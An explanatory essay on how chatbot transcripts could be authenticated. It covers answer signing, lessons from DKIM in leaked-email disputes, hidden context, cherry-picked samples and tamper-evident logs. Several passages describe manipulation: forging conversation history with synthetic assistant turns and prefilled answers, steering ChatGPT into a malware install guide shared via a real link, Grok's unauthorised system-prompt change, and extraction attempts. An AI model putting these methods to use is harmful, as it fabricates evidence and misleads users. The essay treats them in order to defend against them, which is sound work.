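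Signing also makes the provider commit to its records before it knows which ones will matter. It signs the advice about the blood thinner on 3 March, so it can't wait until after the stroke to decide what its records should show. The signature would also stay valid if someone stole the woman's chat, and the thief could use it to prove to strangers that the chat was real.

### Stolen keys and old keys

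Someone who steals a provider's signing key can sign any text with any date, and every forgery will pass signature verification. A provider can make theft harder by keeping the key in hardware that never releases it, but still needs a way to revoke a leaked key.

Under AIRP, when a provider routinely retires a key, seals dated before the retirement remain valid. When the provider reports a key as compromised, every seal made with that key becomes invalid, whatever its date, because a thief could have backdated the seal. The user's software checks the register for either change. Flores recommends that each copy of the register expire after an hour, and software that can't get a fresh copy must treat the answers as unattributed.

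A dishonest provider could abuse the rule for stolen keys. If the woman produced her sealed transcript, the provider could announce that someone had stolen the key, and the seal would stop verifying. Flores concedes that outsiders can't distinguish a real theft from a false claim of one, and advises users to save the result of the check on the day, together with the register they used. A timestamp would strengthen the woman's position. If she had timestamped the sealed answer on 3 March and the provider dated the theft to June, the thief could not have made the seal. AIRP's software would still reject it, but a judge would not have to follow the software. The provider could then only claim that the theft happened before 3 March, which would cast doubt on everything it had signed since the claimed theft.

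AEX software downloads public keys from the signer's website, and Guan advises signers to leave old keys there until the signatures made with them expire. An honest provider might still remove a key after two years as routine cleanup, and then nobody could verify the woman's signature without a trustworthy copy of the key. meawoppl proposes storing old keys in the DNS under dated names, but the provider controls those entries too.

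### Replayed answers and missing signatures

An attacker could record a genuine signed answer and send it in reply to a later question. AIRP prevents this with the random number, which the user's software generates anew for each request. The software rejects a seal that carries a different number and, by default, any seal dated more than five minutes before the answer arrived.

These checks protect the person who asked the question. A newspaper that sees the seal a month later doesn't know which number her software chose, so it learns only that the provider served these bytes "in some exchange", as Flores puts it. The seal doesn't name the user, so another patient could have given the woman his own sealed answer and it would look like hers. He couldn't attach it to a different question without breaking the match with the request hash, so the newspaper should ask for the full request as well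 as the answer.

A provider might also sign answers only when doing so suits it. meawoppl expects companies to compromise in roughly this way, by signing for some customers or models and letting signatures expire. AIRP lets a provider declare publicly that it seals every answer. Software then treats any unsealed answer as invalid, which exposes a go-between that strips seals.

In a public dispute, the same declaration can work against the user. Suppose the provider has promised to seal everything but leaves the seal off the warfarin answer, through a fault or on purpose. When the woman publishes her transcript, the provider can cite its policy and say that an unsealed answer can't be real. The provider could also send the opening seal and withhold the closing one after seeing what the model wrote. Flores acknowledges that this would look much like a dropped connection. The woman's software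 could refuse to display the answer, or it could save a note that the seal was missing. But the note would be a file on her own computer, which she could have written herself, just like the transcript.

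## What signed email shows about proof and privacy

No public dispute about a chatbot has yet involved a provider's signature, but people have argued over signed emails for years. The sender's mail server automatically signs most email on the public internet, using a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Its designers wanted to stop spammers from posing as other people, but journalists later used it to check leaked emails. Their experience is the best guide to what signed chatbot answers would prove and whom they might hurt.

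### How a mail server signs a message

An email consists of a body and a set of headers, such as From, To, Date and Subject. The DKIM signature is another header, which mail programs usually hide. This shortened example is from an email discussed in Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016):

```
a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed
d=hillaryclinton.com; s=google
h=from: ... :date: ... :subject:to:cc
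bh=EHIyNFKU...
b=JgW85tku...
```

The server hashes the body with SHA-256 and stores the result in `bh`. It then hashes the headers listed in `h` together with the body hash (Levine, 2016, *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*) and signs this second hash with the secret key of the domain named in `d`. The signature goes in `b`. The word "relaxed" means that small changes in spacing don't matter, which serves the same purpose as the canonical forms described earlier.

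The domain's owner publishes the domain's public key in the DNS. The fields `s` and `d` give the key's location, in this case `google._domainkey.hillaryclinton.com`. To check the email, a program fetches the key, recomputes both hashes and verifies the signature.

The signature comes from the domain, not from the message's author. The DKIM standard, Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2011), describes it as a way for the domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message. Jon Callas (2016), one of DKIM's designers, wrote in the same discussion as Levine that the designers had deliberately kept the link to the author weak. On some systems, a user can send mail under a colleague's name and still get a valid signature.

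### The Podesta emails

In October 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One appeared to show that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign a debate question in advance. Brazile suggested that someone had doctored the email. Security researcher Robert Graham of Errata Security opened the raw file in a mail program that checks DKIM signatures, and the email passed. When he added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" at the top, it failed the check.

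The signature came from the campaign's domain, because the email was a staff member's reply that quoted Brazile. Graham's check therefore proved that the campaign's server had sent a reply containing these words. That ruled out tampering by the hackers or WikiLeaks, unless they had the signing key. In principle, the staff member could have changed the quotation before sending the reply, just as a developer can put invented earlier answers into a signed request to a chatbot.

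Tim Kaine, Clinton's running mate, raised similar doubts about another email. In it, a consultant complained that someone kept telling senators that Clinton had picked Kaine, a year before the choice was public. Graham and Levine each found the signature valid. As Carroll (2016) wrote in *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?*, the valid signature showed that nobody had altered the email, but not whether the gossip was true.

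The collection as a whole was harder to judge because, as Carroll's experts noted, many of the emails had no signature, and signatures can't reveal whether the hackers held some emails back. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*, from a conservative outlet, reported checking nearly 23,000 of them. About a quarter passed and another quarter failed, though an unaltered email can fail if the domain has since changed its key. The campaign never identified a fake. Experts told Carroll that exposing one would have suggested that the others were real. A chatbot provider that denied screenshots one at a time would have the same problem.

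Callas also warned that mail servers hold signing keys, so a hacker who broke into one could steal the key along with the mail and sign backdated forgeries. In an exchange that Callas quotes, Levine answered that the thieves had tricked Podesta into giving up his account, and that nothing suggested a break-in at Gmail. Callas replied that these keys had been on exposed servers for a long time, so the thieves could have got one from another gang.

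### Kasowitz, Veselnitskaya and Biden

In 2017 a source forwarded emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers, to ProPublica. Kasowitz's law firm did not use DKIM. According to ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC*, the only signature on the message it tested was one that Google had added, under a related system called ARC, when the message arrived in the source's Gmail account. This signature proved that the source had not changed the message after receiving it, which was the reporters' main concern, but it did not prove that the law firm had sent it. ProPublica adds that neither system can show who typed a message, and that a failed check doesn't prove tampering, because some mail servers make small changes such as adding a space.

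In 2018 the Associated Press reported on about 200 documents concerning Natalia Veselnitskaya, a Moscow lawyer who had met Trump's eldest son during the campaign. VOA's *Emails*, which carries the story, calls their source "murky". The AP got them through a group founded by the Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who said he couldn't know where they came from. The unknown source mattered little for the emails with valid signatures. For others, the AP asked people named in the messages to confirm them, or checked private phone numbers and addresses. Neither the signatures nor these other checks could show what the supplier had left out.

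The best-known case began in October 2020, when the New York Post published a PDF of a 2015 email, reportedly from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden. In the email, an adviser to a Ukrainian gas company discussed an introduction to Biden's father, then vice president. The PDF didn't include the email's signature, so nobody could check it. Errata Security (2020) pointed out that whoever made the PDF could also have saved the raw email with its signature. Later that month the Daily Caller sent Graham the raw file, and the signature was valid.

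Google no longer published the key it had used in 2015, so Graham relied on an archived copy. The old key also helped to date the email. A sender can put any date in the Date field, but Google had stopped using this key by 2016 at the latest, so nobody could have forged the email for the 2020 election without stealing the key. DKIM lets a server sign only part of the body, but this signature covered all of it.

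Graham (2020), in *hunter-dkim*, noted that the signature check tied the email to a Gmail account in the adviser's name, and that only other evidence showed that the adviser used that account. Graham also noted that the "introduction" might have been a handshake at a party. Ford (2020), in *Fact Check*, considered it a stretch for the Daily Caller to call the email "unquestionably authentic".

Graham had tested one email, while The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes a test of nearly 129,000 emails on a hard drive said to hold the laptop's data. The experts, one of them Matthew Green, verified nearly 22,000, about one in six. They found no clear evidence of tampering but could not reach a conclusion about most of the rest.

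### Publishing the old secret keys

Green thinks it was a mistake to let DKIM provide this kind of proof. The receiving server needs to check a signature only once, soon after the email is sent, but the signature stays in the mailbox for years. A thief who breaks in today can prove to a newspaper or a blackmail victim that ten-year-old emails are genuine. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, meaning the signer can't credibly deny having signed. Its opposite is deniability, where the recipient can be confident that a message is genuine but can't prove it to outsiders.

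Green calls DKIM's lasting proof an accident, and it was not a goal. But in a 2019 message reproduced in Farrell's *Thinking About DKIM and Surveillance*, Callas recalled that the designers had worried about surveillance from the start and found no good answer. In his view, checking the Podesta emails was exactly the use they had hoped to avoid.

Green proposes that Google and other email companies change their signing keys every few weeks and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that an old email is authentic.

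Simpler measures don't work as well:

- **Deleting old public keys.** Other people keep copies. Proof of Email's *DKIM Archive* lists about 1.19 million keys from 408,372 domains.
- **Adding an expiry date.** The mail administrator Ian Jackson, who blogs as diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, found a signature from the email company Fastmail that was due to expire after one day. Jackson made the checking program use a false date and verified it more than two weeks later.
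- **Telling mail servers to reject old signatures.** An April 2026 draft of DKIM's successor, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana's *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, set a limit of 14 days. A journalist could ignore it.

Jackson wrote a free program that changes a mail server's keys and publishes the old ones. It also adds a warning to each email so that nobody who finds a valid signature years later mistakes it for proof. A signature can still serve as proof for a few days, until the program publishes the key that made it.

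In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green (2019) argue that very frequent key changes are impractical because a mistake could disable an organisation's email and because computers keep old DNS entries for a while. They propose "forward-forgeable" signatures, which keep the same public key for a long time but use a different secret key for each short period. After a delay, the server publishes a small amount of data that lets anyone forge signatures for past periods but not future ones.

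That doesn't protect against a thief who reads emails as they arrive, so KeyForge also has servers sign any email that a person asks to have sent to their own address. Someone who controls a mailbox could have requested any message in it, so the signature doesn't prove to a stranger that the named sender wrote the message. Spammers can't exploit this, because they can forge emails only to themselves.

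Stephen Farrell liked the paper but doubted that anyone could use the design soon. Farrell wrote that replacing DKIM is unrealistic and that hourly key changes already work elsewhere on the internet. Farrell also thought that most damaging leaks come from stored mail, which makes protection against live eavesdroppers less important. If so, Jackson's simple program would provide most of the benefit.

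The strongest objection to both approaches is that they would also protect people whose denials ought to be disproved. If the email companies had published their signing keys within weeks, Brazile and Kaine could have gone on suggesting forgery, and Graham could not have proved anything about the 2015 email. Jackson answers that the doubt would concern facts that ought to be private. That is convincing for love letters, but less so for evidence that a campaign may have seen a debate question in advance.

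Courts would lose less because they can order the recipient's email company to produce its record of having checked the signature on arrival, as a commenter pointed out in a Hacker News discussion started by awulf. Account thieves can't get those records, but journalists usually can't either.

### Should a signed chat stay provable?

None of the large chatbot services signs its answers, so applying the lessons of signed email to them is inference. The case for deniability seems stronger for chatbots than for email, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they may have told nobody else. If every answer carried a lasting signature, someone who stole a user's history could prove that years of these conversations were real.

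DKIM normally covers the sender's address, but the AIRP seal described in the previous section does not name the user. The thief could therefore prove that somebody had the conversation, but would have to connect it to the woman with the blood thinner through details in the text, such as her surgeon's name. Leaving her questions out of the signature would not protect her much, because a chatbot's answers often repeat what the user has said.

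Publishing old keys would solve this problem, but it would also deprive the woman of proof. Suppose the provider published each signing key after two weeks. Her chat took place on 3 March and her stroke on 20 March, so by the time she had reason to want proof, anyone could have forged a signed copy of the chat. Going to court would also help her less than it would in a dispute over email. An email usually leaves records with two companies, and the recipient's often has no stake in the dispute. The provider she would be suing holds the main records of her chat. It could truthfully call publishing its keys a privacy measure, even though doing so would also destroy evidence against it.

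As a compromise, the provider could publish its signing keys after a delay. The woman could then timestamp the signed answer on the evening of 3 March, which would show that the signature existed before outsiders could forge it. A thief who copied her history in May would be too late to get such a timestamp. But she would have to know that evening that the answer might matter. The compromise would also fail if the provider adopted the other half of KeyForge and signed whatever text a user requested, because her signature would then be worthless as proof from the start.

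The provider could instead sign a conversation only when the user asks, as with the "Download" button the Harvard post proposed, or both sides could sign an agreed excerpt. Unsigned conversations would remain deniable. Timing is again a problem, because if the woman asked after her stroke, the provider might guess why and say that it had deleted the chat. A thief logged in to her account could also press the button, so the service would at least have to ask for her password again.

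A better compromise may be to sign everything but store part of the proof separately. DKIM makes stolen email more useful to a thief partly because the signature is stored in the mailbox with the email. A chatbot provider could add a nonce to each answer before hashing and signing it, send the nonce to the user's phone, and keep no copy. Someone who broke into the woman's online account would find the text and perhaps the signature, but could not show that they belonged together. She could still prove the conversation two years later without having foreseen the dispute, if she still had the phone or its backup.

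## Missing context and chosen samples

A user can get a genuine signature on almost any sentence by asking the chatbot to repeat it. For example, she can type "Repeat this exactly: stop taking your warfarin today", let the provider sign the answer, and crop her request out of the screenshot. The answer is unaltered but misleading. If the signature also covers the request, as in AEX, a newspaper that insists on seeing the request will catch her. But the request she typed is only part of what the model received, and the newspaper sees only the answers she chooses to show it.

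### What a record can leave out

Several things can shape an answer without appearing in the record:

- the system prompt
- custom instructions, which the user writes once and the service then applies to all her chats
- the service's memory of earlier conversations
- uploaded files
- tool results, such as web pages that the model fetched
- turns that the user edited, deleted or regenerated

Some of these can mislead even when nobody intends it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the chatbot can use. Suppose the woman told the chatbot in February that her surgeon wanted her off the blood thinner before an operation. In March she opens a new chat and asks about her medicines, and the chatbot, using the February chat, tells her to stop taking it. Her March transcript is complete, and she may honestly believe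 that the chatbot had no reason to give that advice.

Leaving out custom instructions can mislead readers in the same way. If a user has told the service that she writes exam questions for pharmacists, each with one dangerous wrong answer, some of its replies will look alarming to a reader who can't see that instruction. ChatGPT also has projects, which group related chats, and OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that a project's instructions override the user's general ones. So someone who publishes her general instructions to show good faith may be publishing instructions that had no effect on the chat.

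Only the provider can supply the system prompt of its own chat service, and few do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced models. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models and run them with a system prompt of their choice, but neither company disclosed the prompt it used in its own service. A published prompt may also be incomplete. The institute cites a report that one published prompt omitted the descriptions of the model's tools.

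Context has already been disputed in court. The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, relying on his conversations with ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not call the quoted messages fake. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, describe the plaintiffs as having submitted complete records. Signatures on the quoted messages would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about the messages around them.

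### Earlier answers that the model never wrote

Many chat APIs keep no history. For each new answer, a program sends the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier answers, and the API accepts those answers as supplied. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that they can use "synthetic assistant messages". OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example in which the developer writes both the user's "knock knock" and the model's "Who's there?". Developers have good reasons to do this, such as showing the model the style they want.

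A forger can use the same feature. He writes an exchange in which a patient asks about her blood thinner and the assistant answers "Stop taking it today". He adds one more question, whether she should tell her doctor, and sends everything to the API. The model replies that she should, and the provider signs that reply together with a hash of the request. The correctly signed record now contains the dangerous advice, labelled as the assistant's. The signature proves only that the forger's program sent that advice to the provider. To show that the model wrote it, he would need another signature, made when the model gave the advice as its answer. A newspaper should therefore ask for a signature on every answer in the conversation and check that each answer's wording is the same in later requests.

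Some APIs can store the conversation. With OpenAI's, a program can send just its new question and an identifier for the previous response. A hash of that request covers the identifier but none of the earlier text, so a checker also needs OpenAI's copy. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, and longer if they are attached to a stored conversation. Anthropic is testing a similar feature and deletes the stored conversation within an hour of its last use.

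On some models the program can write the beginning of the answer, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic says that models without this feature return an error. In its example, the developer asks for the Latin name for "ant" with three options, starts the answer with "The answer is (" and limits the model to a single token, a small unit of text. The model adds the letter C. A forger who started an answer with "You should stop taking warfarin because" might get a plausible reason back, and the joined text would read as the model's advice. A signature on the model's output alone would cover only the reason, but a careful reader would find the prefilled part in the request.

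Someone can also abuse the length limit. If the model was about to write "Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery, if your surgeon agrees", a low enough limit would leave only "Stop taking warfarin". Anthropic's API reports why each answer ended, and in the ant example it gives the limit as the reason. A signature covering the whole response, including this field, would let readers detect the cut if they checked the field.

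### What shared links show

A link to a page on the provider's own site is the best evidence of a conversation's origin that most users can get today. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* describe what such pages contained in December 2026. The details below about Gemini come from Google's help page as it appeared in April.

| Service | What the page shows | What it leaves out | Whether it can change |
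| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, personal account | The conversation so far or a single answer; images and uploaded files can appear | Everything else in the chat, if the user shares one answer | The owner can update the link or delete it |
| ChatGPT, company or school workspace | The same, but only to members of the workspace | The same | Messages added later can appear |
| Claude | All messages up to the moment of sharing, and documents or programs that Claude made | Attached files and the raw data from connected tools | The owner can add newer messages by sharing again, or switch the link off |
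| Gemini | One question and its answer, or the whole chat; the name of any "Gem" (a customised version of Gemini) | The Gem's instructions, unless the owner includes them | Later edits to the chat don't affect it; Google deletes it after six months by default |

None of the three companies lists the system prompt or the user's memory among the things a shared conversation displays. Uploaded files can also be missing. If the woman had uploaded a letter from her surgeon, a Claude link would show the advice without the letter, and the figures or instructions that Claude took from the letter would seem to come from the model.

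Readers should also save and timestamp a copy of the page on the day they see it, because the owner can remove the page or, on ChatGPT and Claude, replace it with a newer snapshot. The provider could also change it. Xing and colleagues warn that a page generated by the server might omit or reorder what the user meant to share.

Criminals have exploited people's trust in these links. *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), from the security company Kaspersky, describes a campaign aimed at people who searched for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attackers bought Google advertisements that led to an installation guide on chatgpt.com, which told Mac users to paste in a command that installed password-stealing software. The page was a shared chat. The attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide, then cleaned up the chat so that only the instructions remained. A notice above the text identified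 it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user.

Checking the address would have shown that the page was on OpenAI's site and that ChatGPT wrote the text, but it would not have prevented the theft. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* reported a similar attack that used a genuine claude.ai link.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began inserting remarks about the largely unsupported claim of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. A user might ask why companies find it hard to replace their software and get a paragraph about attacks on farmers. People posted accurate screenshots of these replies.

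xAI, the company that makes Grok, explained the episode in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, and the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

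If xAI had been signing Grok's replies that day, all the signatures would have been valid. A reader with the signed question and answer would have known exactly what Grok wrote but could only have guessed why. Plausible explanations would have included the training data, a prank by the user, or a bug in the software that selects posts for Grok to read. xAI said the cause was an added instruction that users could not see. Outsiders had to accept this largely on trust, because the company did not name the person who made the change or release its text.

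Grok generated an explanation blaming a "rogue employee", but nothing suggests that the model had any inside knowledge. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is not much more reliable. In July 2025 a user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the model, and it seemed to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first reported this as a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display fault. When another user extracted a prompt, Willison noted that Grok might have found the ordinary version's prompt by searching the web.

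Publishing the prompts helped less than xAI had promised. That same month, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the company blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that the line never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributed this to a manual publishing process and urged the company to automate updates. Even with automatic updates, outsiders would have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use.

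A provider could partly make up for missing context by signing a hash of everything the model received, including the system prompt, memory and tool results, with a nonce to stop others from guessing the contents. It would not have to publish any of this. If a court later ordered it to disclose the prompt, a substitute would not match the hash. This would work only if the provider had hashed the real input at the time.

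### One answer out of many attempts

When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached examples in which ChatGPT had reproduced passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts of the articles. It added that its models don't typically behave this way even with such prompts, which suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to copy or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI called the copying a "rare bug".

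The complaint about pasted excerpts concerns context, and anyone could assess it by reading the full requests. The complaint about cherry-picking concerns chance, because a chatbot's answers vary at random. If an answer has probability p on each attempt, and the attempts don't affect each other, then the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

The term (1 - p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n fail. Take an answer that comes up once in a thousand times:

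| Attempts | Chance of getting the answer at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A program can make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon, so a person can get a genuine transcript of almost any behavior that a model shows once in a thousand attempts.

If enough people use a service, some will get dangerous answers without anyone trying hard to get one. Suppose a million people ask about their medicines and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. About ten people will get a dangerous answer, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 10,000. Those ten may post their screenshots, while the others have nothing worth posting. Many of the real AI Overviews that embarrassed Google probably became famous this way. Even together, they were weak evidence of how often the service went wrong.

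What a single transcript shows about frequency therefore depends on how its owner obtained it. Suppose the woman decided in advance to publish whatever came back, asked once, and got the advice to stop her blood thinner. If the model gave that advice less than 5% of the time, she would have had less than a 5% chance of getting it, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 5%. Now suppose she pressed "regenerate" 200 times and kept the one bad answer. The same reasoning then shows only that the rate is at least about one in 3,900. The published transcript, and any signature on it, would be the same in both cases.

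OpenAI's chat logs could show how often ordinary users get copied articles. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge in the copyright litigation upheld an order for OpenAI to produce an entire sample of 20 million logs. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which would have left out the total needed to calculate a rate. A low rate in these logs would show that ordinary users rarely push the model to copy articles, but it would not refute the newspaper's examples, which show what the model can produce when someone does.

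### When nobody can reproduce the answer

A provider whose model is accused of giving dangerous advice may ask it the same question again, get a safe answer and suggest that the transcript is a fake. A reporter checking the transcript may ask 20 times. If the model gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time, all 20 answers will be safe about 82% of the time, even though the transcript is genuine and the model hasn't changed.

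Failures do set an upper limit on the rate. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 - p) ≈ -p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 safe answers and no bad ones, the reporter can say with 95% confidence that the bad answer comes up less than 1% of the time. After 20, the limit is about 15% (14% by the exact formula), which would be far too high for medical advice. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million safe answers.

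The limit also applies only to the system that the reporter tested in May, even if that system gave three million safe answers. The woman's chat took place on 3 March, and by May the provider may have updated the model, rewritten the system prompt or blocked the question by hand, as Google did with some searches in 2024. The reporter's account will also have a different memory from the woman's, and perhaps different custom instructions.

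This problem also arose in the copyright case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles. Later logs could have made the copying look rarer than it had been.

Even a successful reproduction supports the woman's transcript only indirectly, because a forger could have learned what the chatbot tends to say and typed it up.

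### What a claim about behaviour needs

Suppose that the newspaper stops arguing about one transcript and tests the chatbot itself. It sends the woman's question 500 times, and six answers tell her to stop the drug. The measured rate is 1.2%, and chance alone could make the true rate anything from about 0.4% to 2.6%. For outsiders to judge this result, the newspaper would have to publish:

- the full request, including any system prompt, earlier turns, files and tools
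- the settings, such as the limit on length and how much randomness the model uses
- the exact version of the model and the dates of the test
- the number of attempts, including those that failed or returned an error
- the rule for deciding which answers count as harmful and which transcripts to print

It should also publish all 500 answers. Readers could then recount the six, look for harmful answers the newspaper missed, and decide whether "ask your surgeon about stopping" belongs with the dangerous ones. They could also send the same request themselves and compare rates, if the provider still offered that version of the model. With only the six bad answers, they could confirm that those answers are alarming but not check how often such answers appeared.

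Published transcripts don't show how many other runs the newspaper left out. It might have run 500 attempts on each of ten wordings and reported the worst. It could address this suspicion by timestamping its plan, including the wording and the number of attempts, before the test, although it could also timestamp several plans and disclose only one. The provider's usage records would be harder to get around because they show how many requests the newspaper's account sent. A newspaper confident of its method could ask the provider to release that number.

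The test would also have to run on the product the woman used, the ordinary chat website, where the provider adds its own system prompt and perhaps a safety filter. Reporters will find it easiest to send 500 questions through the API, where they control the system prompt, but a rate of 1.2% there could be 0.1% or 5% on the website. Only the provider can run the website's exact configuration 500 times without entering each chat by hand.

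## Tamper-evident logs of conversations

Hashes and signatures protect the records that somebody chooses to present, but they don't help outsiders notice missing ones, such as an answer that the provider deleted or the 199 answers that a user discarded before publishing the 200th. For that, outsiders need a list that its keeper can't secretly shorten. Engineers have built such lists, called transparency logs, for other purposes, and in 2026 several groups proposed versions for AI conversations.

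### Proving that an entry is in the log

A hash chain reveals changes, but checking it is slow. Someone who has only the last digest of a million-entry chain and wants to confirm entry 3 must work through all the later entries. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces this work to a few hashes. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, called the root. With eight entries, and H standing for SHA-256, the calculation is:

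```
h1 = H(entry 1), h2 = H(entry 2), ... h8 = H(entry 8)

h12 = H(h1 + h2)    h34 = H(h3 + h4)
h56 = H(h5 + h6)    h78 = H(h7 + h8)

h1234 = H(h12 + h34)
h5678 = H(h56 + h78)

root = H(h1234 + h5678)
```

Suppose the blood-thinner chat is entry 3 and a newspaper already has the root. The operator sends the newspaper the chat and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The newspaper then computes:

```
h3    = H(entry 3)
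h34   = H(h3 + h4)
h1234 = H(h12 + h34)
root  = H(h1234 + h5678)
```

If the result equals the root the newspaper already had, the chat is in the log. To pass off a different chat as entry 3, the operator would have to find other data with the same digest, which nobody can do. The newspaper doesn't see the other seven entries, but it does receive h4, a plain hash of entry 4, so it could test guesses about that entry if the contents were predictable. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

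In a log that lists entries in order of arrival, proving that a chat is absent takes more work than proving that it is present, because a checker has to go through every entry.

### Signed tree heads and split views

An operator could build a different tree for each person who asks and give each of them a different root. The operator therefore signs the root at regular intervals, together with the number of entries and the time. Anyone who keeps one of these signed tree heads can later show which root the operator committed to.

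Suppose the newspaper saved a tree head on Monday, when the log had six entries, and that the log has eight on Tuesday. The operator can show that Tuesday's log still begins with Monday's six entries by sending a consistency proof, which in this case consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The newspaper uses them to compute both roots:

```
Monday's root  = H(h1234 + h56)
Tuesday's root = H(h1234 + H(h56 + h78))
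```

If the operator had altered entry 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no three hashes could produce both roots.

The operator could still keep two logs, showing the woman one that contains her chat and a court one that doesn't. Each log would pass the checks described so far. This is called a split view. The woman and the court can expose it by comparing their signed tree heads. If the two heads have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has cheated, because only the operator could have signed both. If the numbers differ, they can demand a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to produce. But somebody has to compare the heads. Engineers call the routine exchange of tree heads "gossip".

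Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, covers the certificates that browsers use to check websites. A certificate authority might issue a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, by mistake or after a break-in. Certificates therefore go into public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested, while independent monitors check that no entries are changed or removed. Chrome and other browsers reject a certificate that comes without a signed promise from a log's operator to include it.

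An impostor has little reason to keep a certificate out of the log, because browsers that require logging would reject it. Chat software could similarly refuse to display an answer until it had proof that the answer was logged. But most people use the provider's own app, so the provider would have to enforce the rule against itself.

### How VCT records an account

Xing and colleagues designed VCT, their system for verifiable transcripts, because they think public logs are a poor fit for chats. Outsiders can't audit private conversations. Users delete conversations and continue old ones, which an append-only list doesn't allow for. Two competing histories in a public log suggest a dishonest operator, but a chat gets a second history whenever the user regenerates an answer.

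VCT instead builds a separate structure for each account. Suppose the woman asks about her medicines, then asks whether to stop the blood thinner, and regenerates the second answer twice. The calculation, slightly simplified, is:

```
p1  = H(0  + question 1 + answer 1  + model settings + files + time)
p2a = H(p1 + question 2 + answer 2a + model settings + files + time)
p2b = H(p1 + question 2 + answer 2b + model settings + files + time)
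p2c = H(p1 + question 2 + answer 2c + model settings + files + time)

conversation root = Merkle root of p2a, p2b and p2c
account root      = Merkle root of all her conversation roots
```

The three versions of the second answer form three branches with a common beginning. If the user had pressed "regenerate" 200 times, a court that saw the whole conversation would find every attempt, but not the system prompt or the service's memory, because VCT does not hash them.

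After every new pair, the woman's device and the server agree on a new account root:

1. The server adds the pair, computes the new root, signs it with the time, and sends it along with the hashes needed to check it.
2. Her device confirms that the update starts from the last root it saved, then recomputes the new root from the question and answer it received.
3. If the roots match, the device signs the new one too.
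4. The server checks her signature and stores both.

Once the user and the provider have both signed the account root, neither can change the account without the other's key. This also protects an honest provider. If the user produced a chat dated 3 March that was missing from the root both had signed on 4 March, the provider could open the account to the court and show that the chat wasn't there. The user could still claim to have used a different account.

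Her device normally keeps only the latest root, the two signatures and her keys, while the server keeps the conversations. After her stroke, the provider could therefore refuse to supply the text and the hashes linking it to the root. She would still have the signed 32-byte root but could not show what it stood for. Saving the chat and its proof on the day of the chat would prevent this.

### Deletion, several devices and shared excerpts

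When the woman deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root in the account tree with a new hash:

```
deleted root = H("DEL_SESSION" + old conversation root + time of deletion)
```

After someone deletes a conversation, the server can hide or erase the text, but the account still shows that the conversation existed and when it was deleted. Before a device can delete anything, it must sync to the latest account root, and other devices must acknowledge the deletion before they can add new messages. Otherwise a phone might continue a conversation that a laptop had just deleted.

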